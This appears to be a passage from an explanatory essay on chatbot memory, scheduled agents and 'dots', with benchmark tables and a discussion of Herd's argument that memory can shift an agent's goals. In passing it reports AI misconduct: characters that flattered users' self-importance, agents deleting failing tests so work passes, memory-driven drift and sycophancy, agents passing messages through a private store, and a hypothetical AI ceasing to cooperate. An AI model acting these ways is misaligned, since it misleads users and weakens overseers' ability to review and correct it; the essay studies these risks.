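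One reply to the original post objected that it says too little about what the users believed. If they thought they were helping a conscious being in distress, the reply argued, spending months on its behalf was misguided altruism, and the comparison with a parasite explains nothing. Lopez answered that the users' good motives don't change what the characters do to them, and that many users were also moved by a sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Both accounts could be true of the same person, but they lead to different expectations, since a user who acts on a belief should stop when the belief goes. In Lopez's follow-up, one user did stop after six months, when the newer model Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged ChatGPT's claims and the story no longer seemed credible.

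Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, citing users who were upset to find what looked like copies of their own insights. But similar reports may not be independent evidence, since a user who has read about spirals may bring them into the conversation, and a model may have learned about them from earlier posts. Lopez partly anticipates this when she says that GPT-4o produces the same themes without a seed or much encouragement. That suggests the model has a tendency toward these themes, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity among the Reddit accounts came from that tendency and how much from users copying one another.

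*Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI*, an essay replying to Lopez, would extend the term "parasitic AI" to any system that uses people merely as a means to complete a machine's goals. That could include an agent on RentAHuman, but the workers there know what they are paid for and can refuse, and the wider term would hide this difference. *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction might be that the characters whose seeds are easiest to copy spread most, regardless of what they do for the people who copy them. Lopez has been archiving spores, and with enough dated examples, someone could test this.

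## Memory and scheduling features that replace the user

The Reddit users who restored their chatbot characters saved text and pasted it into new chats by hand. Software now does this for any project. It stores information outside the model, adds parts of it to later sessions, and starts the model at a set time or in response to an event. The model is usually still stateless, but software now selects much of its input, and Ines no longer has to open the chat for the next session to begin.

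### How the software remembers

The simplest kind of agent memory is a list of saved facts, which OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* introduced in February 2024. When Ines asks ChatGPT to remember her rent limit, the model writes a short entry, and the program saves it and includes it in the input at the start of later chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends this for anything a user always wants the model to take into account. The early version relied on strong cues such as an explicit request, so it missed most of what users didn't ask it to save. Entries also go out of date. If Ines can pay more rent in March and doesn't mention it, the chatbot will keep advising against workshops she can now afford.

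A program can also search past chats, a method engineers call retrieval. Typically, it cuts old conversations into passages and converts each passage, along with the new message, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the passages whose numbers are closest to the message's to the input. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, notes that when ChatGPT gained access to past chats in April 2025, only paying users had the feature.

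Retrieval fails when the passage that matters doesn't resemble the question. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who books hotel A for $200. Hotel B later drops to $160, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. The right choice depends on the cancellation terms, which a search for hotel B's price may not find. Even with the whole history in its input, the model can overlook the terms.

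ChatGPT now also keeps a profile of each user. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews many conversations and records what seems useful. The process also revises the profile over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as continuous prose, sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. According to an OpenAI help page, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

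Long sessions need memory too, because the context window fills up. The program then has the model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. In the engineering overview *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) warns that the goal loses detail when a model summarises earlier summaries, and calls this the most common reason agents do things nobody asked for. Anthropic found that summaries weren't enough for very long jobs, so its program ends the session and builds a new one from a structured handoff file.

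Programming agents often keep their notes in ordinary files. One popular method, the Ralph loop, is a short script that repeatedly takes the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and the notes, calls the agent, runs tests, adds the outcome to a progress file and updates the list. Anthropic's version starts with an agent that expands the user's request into a detailed list of features. Later sessions each work on one feature, run the tests and leave a note. The prompt forbids removing tests, because agents commonly delete a failing test to make the work pass.

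The most complete kind of memory is a stored execution state, a record of what the agent did and where it stopped. Anthropic's hosted service adds every thought, command and result to a log that it never overwrites. If the computer running the agent crashes, another can load the log and continue. Without saved progress, an agent that fails on the 201st document after four hours has to start over.

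Li and colleagues' system, FlowState, gives such a record more structure. It sorts entries by type, such as the user's preferences, outside information and the agent's own judgements, and links related entries. The model's input contains only an index of short summaries, and the model opens the entries it needs. In the hotel example, the model would open the earlier booking decision, follow the link to the cancellation terms and keep hotel A.

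| Kind of memory | Who writes it | Who reads it | Typical loss | Can the user see and edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | The model, usually on request | The model, in later chats | Anything nobody asked it to save | Yes, entry by entry |
| Search over past chats, with a profile | The chat program and a background process | The model, when the program selects something | Passages that don't resemble the question, and details missing from the profile | Partly, through a summary |
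| Summary of a full context | The model | The model, for the rest of the job | Details, and eventually parts of the goal | Depends on the product |
| Notes in files | The agent or a person | The next session and the user | Whatever the writer leaves out | Yes, like any other file |
| Stored execution state | The program and the agent | The program after a failure, and the agent when it looks something up | Little from the record, but the agent may not open the right entry | Developers can inspect it, while ordinary users may see only a history of runs |

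### Timers and events instead of Monday mornings

Scheduling takes over Ines's job of starting the model. In January 2025, ChatGPT gained a feature called Tasks, which lets it act at set times and notify the user by email or phone (Fortune, 2025). Examples included a daily reminder to practise the guitar and a summary of the day's financial news.

In a guide, OpenAI recommends running a task once in an ordinary chat, refining the result, and then telling ChatGPT when to repeat it. ChatGPT stores the instruction and starts a new run each time. Users can view past runs, edit the instruction, or pause or delete the task. The separate page for scheduled tasks arrived only in June 2026, and Engadget's reporter admitted in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* to never having thought of asking a chatbot to do something later.

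A scheduled task can run without all the information the model needs. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that a task created inside a project (a folder for related chats and files) can't open the files stored there. If Ines's rent limit appears only in a document she uploaded to her project, a task she schedules there would search for workshops without that limit.

Since 25 August 2026, a task can also start when a Gmail message arrives, someone writes in a Slack channel, or a programming project changes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The landlord's reply that waited ten days while Ines was ill could now start the model at once. The model could draft an answer, but an action that requires her approval would still wait for her. On the same day, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer jobs, became able to use some websites where the user has signed in.

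On 29 September OpenAI combined these functions in agents it calls dots. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe dots as always on and able to make progress between conversations. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and is the same agent across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Since 28 October dots have also been able to text some users first.

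Users can choose which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. When a dot has no assignment, it does its own research through read-only connections, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval. A dot working for Ines would take the next step and also look for steps she hasn't thought of.

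Other companies offer products similar to ChatGPT. Digital Trends names Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and Osmani describes services from Anthropic and Google for companies that build their own agents. OpenAI also sells agents to organisations and says they can handle entire workflows (OpenAI, 2026). The most recent addition, in November, lets a dot buy things, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes. The table lists the main steps and the jobs they take over from the user.

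| Date | Product | New ability | The user's job it takes over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ChatGPT | Saved facts | Storing | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT | Tasks that run at set times | Starting | Fortune |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT, paid plans | Reference to all past chats | Storing | Willison |
| 3 June 2025 | ChatGPT, free plan | Reference to recent chats | Storing | OpenAI |
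| April 2026 | Claude Managed Agents | Hosted agents with a lasting log | Storing and acting | Osmani |
| April 2026 | Google's Agent Platform | Agents that run for days, with long-term memory | Storing and acting | Osmani |
| 22 May 2026 | ChatGPT for organisations | Shared agents that handle whole workflows | Acting | OpenAI |
| Mid-2026 | ChatGPT | A new version of the automatically updated profile | Storing | OpenAI |
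| 25 August 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Tasks that start on a new message; use of signed-in websites | Starting and acting | OpenAI |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots in ChatGPT | Agents that work between conversations | Storing, starting and acting | OpenAI |
| 28 October 2026 | Dots in ChatGPT | Texting the user first | Starting | OpenAI |
| 13 November 2026 | Dots in ChatGPT | Purchases that the user approves | Acting | OpenAI |

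These products change quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier agent, now directs users to ChatGPT Work. The news site Pulse 2.0 reports that OpenAI also ended Pulse, a daily briefing, and suggested scheduled tasks as a replacement. Anyone who leaves a six-month project to such a product depends on the company to keep it running.

### Tests of memory across sessions

ChatGPT's memory has improved greatly in OpenAI's own tests, which use prompts that the model can answer well only by using something from an earlier chat. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT recalled the relevant facts in 41.5% of cases with the 2024 version of memory, 67.9% with the 2025 version and 82.8% with the 2026 version. Its score for taking users' preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3% over the same two years.

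A project usually depends on several facts. If Ines's next step depends on five, and the model independently has an 82.8% chance of recalling each, it recalls all five about 39% of the time. OpenAI also designed the tests itself and compared ChatGPT only with earlier versions, so the scores don't show whether memory works better than pasting in a complete set of notes.

Li and colleagues tested memory on jobs whose later parts depend on earlier ones. The jobs come from MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark by He and colleagues, and include buying products that belong together, planning a group trip, and solving mathematics and physics problems. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the jobs with several kinds of memory. ReasoningBank, BM25 and Mem0 retrieve stored information from earlier work, while ZipAct replaces the history with a short description of the current state. For comparison, the model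 also did the jobs with the full history in its input. This is itself a simple kind of memory, so the study did not test the model without memory. The first four columns of scores show how much progress the model made, and the last shows the share of jobs it completed, averaged across the four kinds.

| Memory | Shopping | Group travel | Mathematics | Physics | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
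| Full history | 21.1% | 3.1% | 50.4% | 72.5% | 21.3% |
| ReasoningBank | 31.1% | 3.5% | 45.6% | 64.0% | 21.9% |
| BM25 | 22.1% | 5.2% | 49.8% | 60.6% | 17.0% |
| Mem0 | 25.8% | 3.4% | 42.0% | 53.6% | 15.0% |
| ZipAct | 17.8% | 3.8% | 50.7% | 68.5% | 21.3% |
| FlowState | 42.9% | 12.6% | 55.5% | 74.0% | 25.9% |

Memory systems sometimes made results worse. In mathematics and physics, all three retrieval systems scored lower than using the full history. With Mem0, the share of physics jobs the model completed fell from 55% to 35%. A derivation often needs an exact earlier result, so retrieving a similar one doesn't help. In shopping, all three systems improved progress over the full history, perhaps because much of that history is irrelevant. Combining ZipAct with BM25 produced no consistent gain.

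FlowState had the best progress score on every kind of job and used 43% fewer tokens than the full history. But some of its lead comes from very few jobs. The physics results move in steps of five percentage points, which suggests there were 20 jobs, so its 60% to 55% lead in completed jobs there would be one job. In group travel, it completed 0.74% of jobs, against 0.37% with the full history. Li and colleagues designed FlowState themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

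A second test used τ³-Bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers and must follow a company's rules. Compared with the full history, FlowState raised the pass rate from 58.0% to 78.0% for an airline and from 73.7% to 81.6% for a shop, but in the shop the accuracy of the agent's individual actions fell from 90.4% to 85.5%. The gains come from organising the record better while keeping the same model, so they support the view that some of a model's failures on long tasks come from how the record is stored.

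Memory can also carry errors forward. Li and colleagues cite the STALE test, which showed that agents may not recognise when an older memory is no longer valid, even if the new information is available. Another test, MINTEval, showed that memories interfere with one another when they change often. Osmani describes a related problem, memory drift, in which an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual cases and applies it everywhere. If two customers ask about Sunday opening in the first week, Ines's agent might record that customers prefer Sundays and plan her working hours around that.

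It is harder to say whether memory makes a chatbot more flattering. A profile contains the user's opinions and hopes, which give a model that tends to agree with people more to agree with. One ChatGPT user wrote in 2025 that the model appeared to share the user's values and interests as its memory file grew, but this is one person's impression, and the model may only have adapted its examples. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues doesn't settle the question because it measured how memory affected users, not how much the chatbot agreed with them.

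Ines could test this. Since August, ChatGPT users have been able to include memory in temporary chats, which leave it out by default. She could ask for an opinion of the loan in ten temporary chats with her profile and ten without it. If the model praises the loan more often when it has her profile, something in the profile is influencing its advice.

### Herd's argument that memory changes alignment

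Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that stored information can change what an agent in effect pursues. Alignment here means how well an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want, and AGI is an AI system with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work.

Herd expects companies to build agents that learn as they work, because such agents would be more useful. He compares a stateless model to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns from the job. Even someone who only enters data gets better by noticing which mistakes are common. An agent that stores the solution to a problem can also reuse it instead of having to find it again and risk failing. Herd named summaries, retrieval and fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's weights) as existing techniques, but in spring 2025 he thought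 agents were not yet competent enough to direct their own learning. ChatGPT's background process has since begun to choose what to keep without being asked, although it stores facts about the user rather than lessons the agent draws for itself.

New beliefs change how someone pursues old goals. Herd's example is a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people and store that conclusion in memory. The wording of its goal would stay the same, but it would apply the goal differently in every later session. Developers can't simply block learning, because the same memory also holds useful knowledge, such as which folder reports belong in.

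In the drift calculation, the model's lean stays constant, but if Herd is right, it could grow. Suppose Ines asks twice about electric bicycles and the agent stores a note that she is interested in expanding. Later sessions propose more stock, she asks about the proposals, and the agent takes her questions as further evidence of interest. Memory could also shrink the lean, for instance if the agent stores her instruction never to suggest a loan. Herd thinks an agent reflecting on its own beliefs might become more consistent, and that this could be good or bad for alignment.

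Some readers of the post thought Herd hadn't gone far enough. One called memory a main reason most current alignment work will fail with future systems. Herd replied that these agents will still have a language model at their core, so aligning the model remains useful, but that current methods probably leave a gap. Another reader expected an aligned AI system to conclude that its widespread use harms humanity and stop cooperating. Herd said that an agent's reasoning could lead to many conclusions, including this one, and that it is very hard to predict which.

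Other readers discussed whether ChatGPT's April 2025 memory feature had changed the model itself. One thought OpenAI might be fine-tuning a version for each user. Another considered this almost certainly wrong, because OpenAI would have to keep each user's version on particular machines and could no longer send requests to whichever machine was free. A later reply agreed, noting that ChatGPT seemed either to recall a detail from another chat or to miss it entirely. That pattern fits retrieval, while fine-tuning would more likely produce vague recall. The difference matters for Herd's argument because someone can find and delete a sentence that has changed an agent's behaviour, but a change in the weights is much harder to locate.

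There is still little evidence that such shifts happen. Herd mentions chatbots that claim to be self-aware and long conversations between models that end in radical statements, but he had not read deeply about these reports or reproduced them. The discounts that returned in Anthropic's office shop suggest the opposite problem, in which a tendency outlasts a decision. Herd proposes giving agents simple memory systems in text-based simulated worlds and recording how their beliefs change, which researchers could do without waiting for more competent agents.

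### What happens to the moment of review

Memory removes the chore of pasting notes into a new chat every Monday. But when Ines pasted them, she also saw what she had decided, and the model could do nothing more until she came back. If the model runs on a timer, a project that would have ended when she lost interest continues until she stops it. The argument about an adviser and its followers therefore no longer depends on unusually persistent users, at least for the steps that software can carry out.

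She also corrects less if she looks less often. In the drift calculation, weekly corrections kept the drift below b/c, where b is the lean per session and c is the fraction of the drift she corrects. That limit was four sessions' worth of lean. If the agent completes k runs between her reviews, the limit becomes k × b/c. With weekly runs and a review every fourth week, the limit is 16 sessions' worth, and the drift reaches about 13 within the half-year. The calculation assumes she still corrects a quarter of the drift each time, although a month of finished work is probably harder to undo than a week's.

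Developers keep some review by making the agent pause for approval. Osmani notes that simple versions work badly because the request gets buried among other messages and the situation changes before anyone answers. Newer systems store the agent's full state, wait for hours without using computing power, and continue from the same point. OpenAI says ChatGPT Work always asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as a payment. GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs dots, has extra monitoring that can pause a conversation if an agent may have misread its instructions.

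These pauses protect Ines best against a wrong action, such as paying the wrong supplier. They give her less control over the direction of the work, which the agent sets through many small choices that need no approval, such as which suppliers to research, which emails to mention and which options to leave out. When the agent asks her to pay for six electric bicycles, the supplier and the price may be correct, but Ines would have to raise the question of whether a repair shop should sell electric bicycles.

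On 9 October, OpenAI released a test version of a feature that reduces the user's part further. After each reply in Codex, its programming product, the software suggests the user's next message. The user presses Tab to accept the suggestion and can edit it before sending. The feature is on by default for subscribers who have access. It can save typing when the next step is obvious. But when a user accepts one suggestion after another, the software is writing both sides of the conversation and the user is approving the course it proposes. A useful study would measure how often people edit the suggestions and whether projects end differently when the feature is off.

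Memory also makes some kinds of review easier, because it leaves a record. Ines can read the summary of her profile, correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. She can open the history of a scheduled task and see when its results began to change. On a Mac, subscribers to some plans can turn on a record of their activity in apps and websites, inspect it and delete items. When Ines supplied the context herself, her only record was a document that she kept rewriting, and it didn't show that the sentence about repairs had been lost.

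The record has gaps, however. Caswell reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that OpenAI acknowledges the summary may not show everything in the profile. Caswell adds that a user can easily spot a wrong fact she once stated, while a wrong assumption the system made about her is much harder to see. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns it on again. Agents can also keep records in places their users never look. In August 2026, METR reported that a group of agents had shared messages through a store of their own.

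Osmani points out that checking 24 hours of an agent's work is also a real burden on people, and recommends that agents produce things a person can review quickly, such as test results and short reports. He also advises writing down what counts as finished before the agent starts, so that it can't change the definition along the way. Ines could write in a file the agent can read but not edit that the shop repairs bicycles, and ask every month for a comparison of the agent's work with that sentence. The agent could still judge its own work too favorably, so a different model should make the comparison.

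### What people still supply

An agent with memory and a timer still needs someone else's money to buy things. Before a dot makes a purchase, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The dot never receives the real card number. In November 2026, the service was available only to some adult subscribers in the United States. These limits are OpenAI's choices, not technical constraints. Anthropic had already let Claude order stock and set prices in its office shop, at the company's expense.

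Someone also has to be legally responsible. An agent can fill in a lease, but the landlord needs a tenant who is bound by it. OpenAI set similar requirements for a business service it introduced on 10 November. An owner or authorised representative has to claim the business, and a person has to pass an identity check before publishing information about it. Some businesses can then create an agent to answer customers' questions, but they have to review and publish it themselves.

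Ines can delegate much of the ordering, the appointments and the letters to her agent, but physical work still needs people, whether she repairs the bicycles herself or the agent hires a stranger to collect a part. The workshop also needs somebody who can recognise a bent frame and tell a customer that the repair isn't worth the price.

Ines also supplies the goal, at least at first. When she ran the project from her own notes, the goal could drop out of them. An agent with memory can also keep working towards the goal she set in January months after she has given it up. If she has learned by May that she enjoys teaching repair classes more than running a shop, a chatbot that waits for her will get that update in her next message, but a dot may already have found three more suppliers for the shop.
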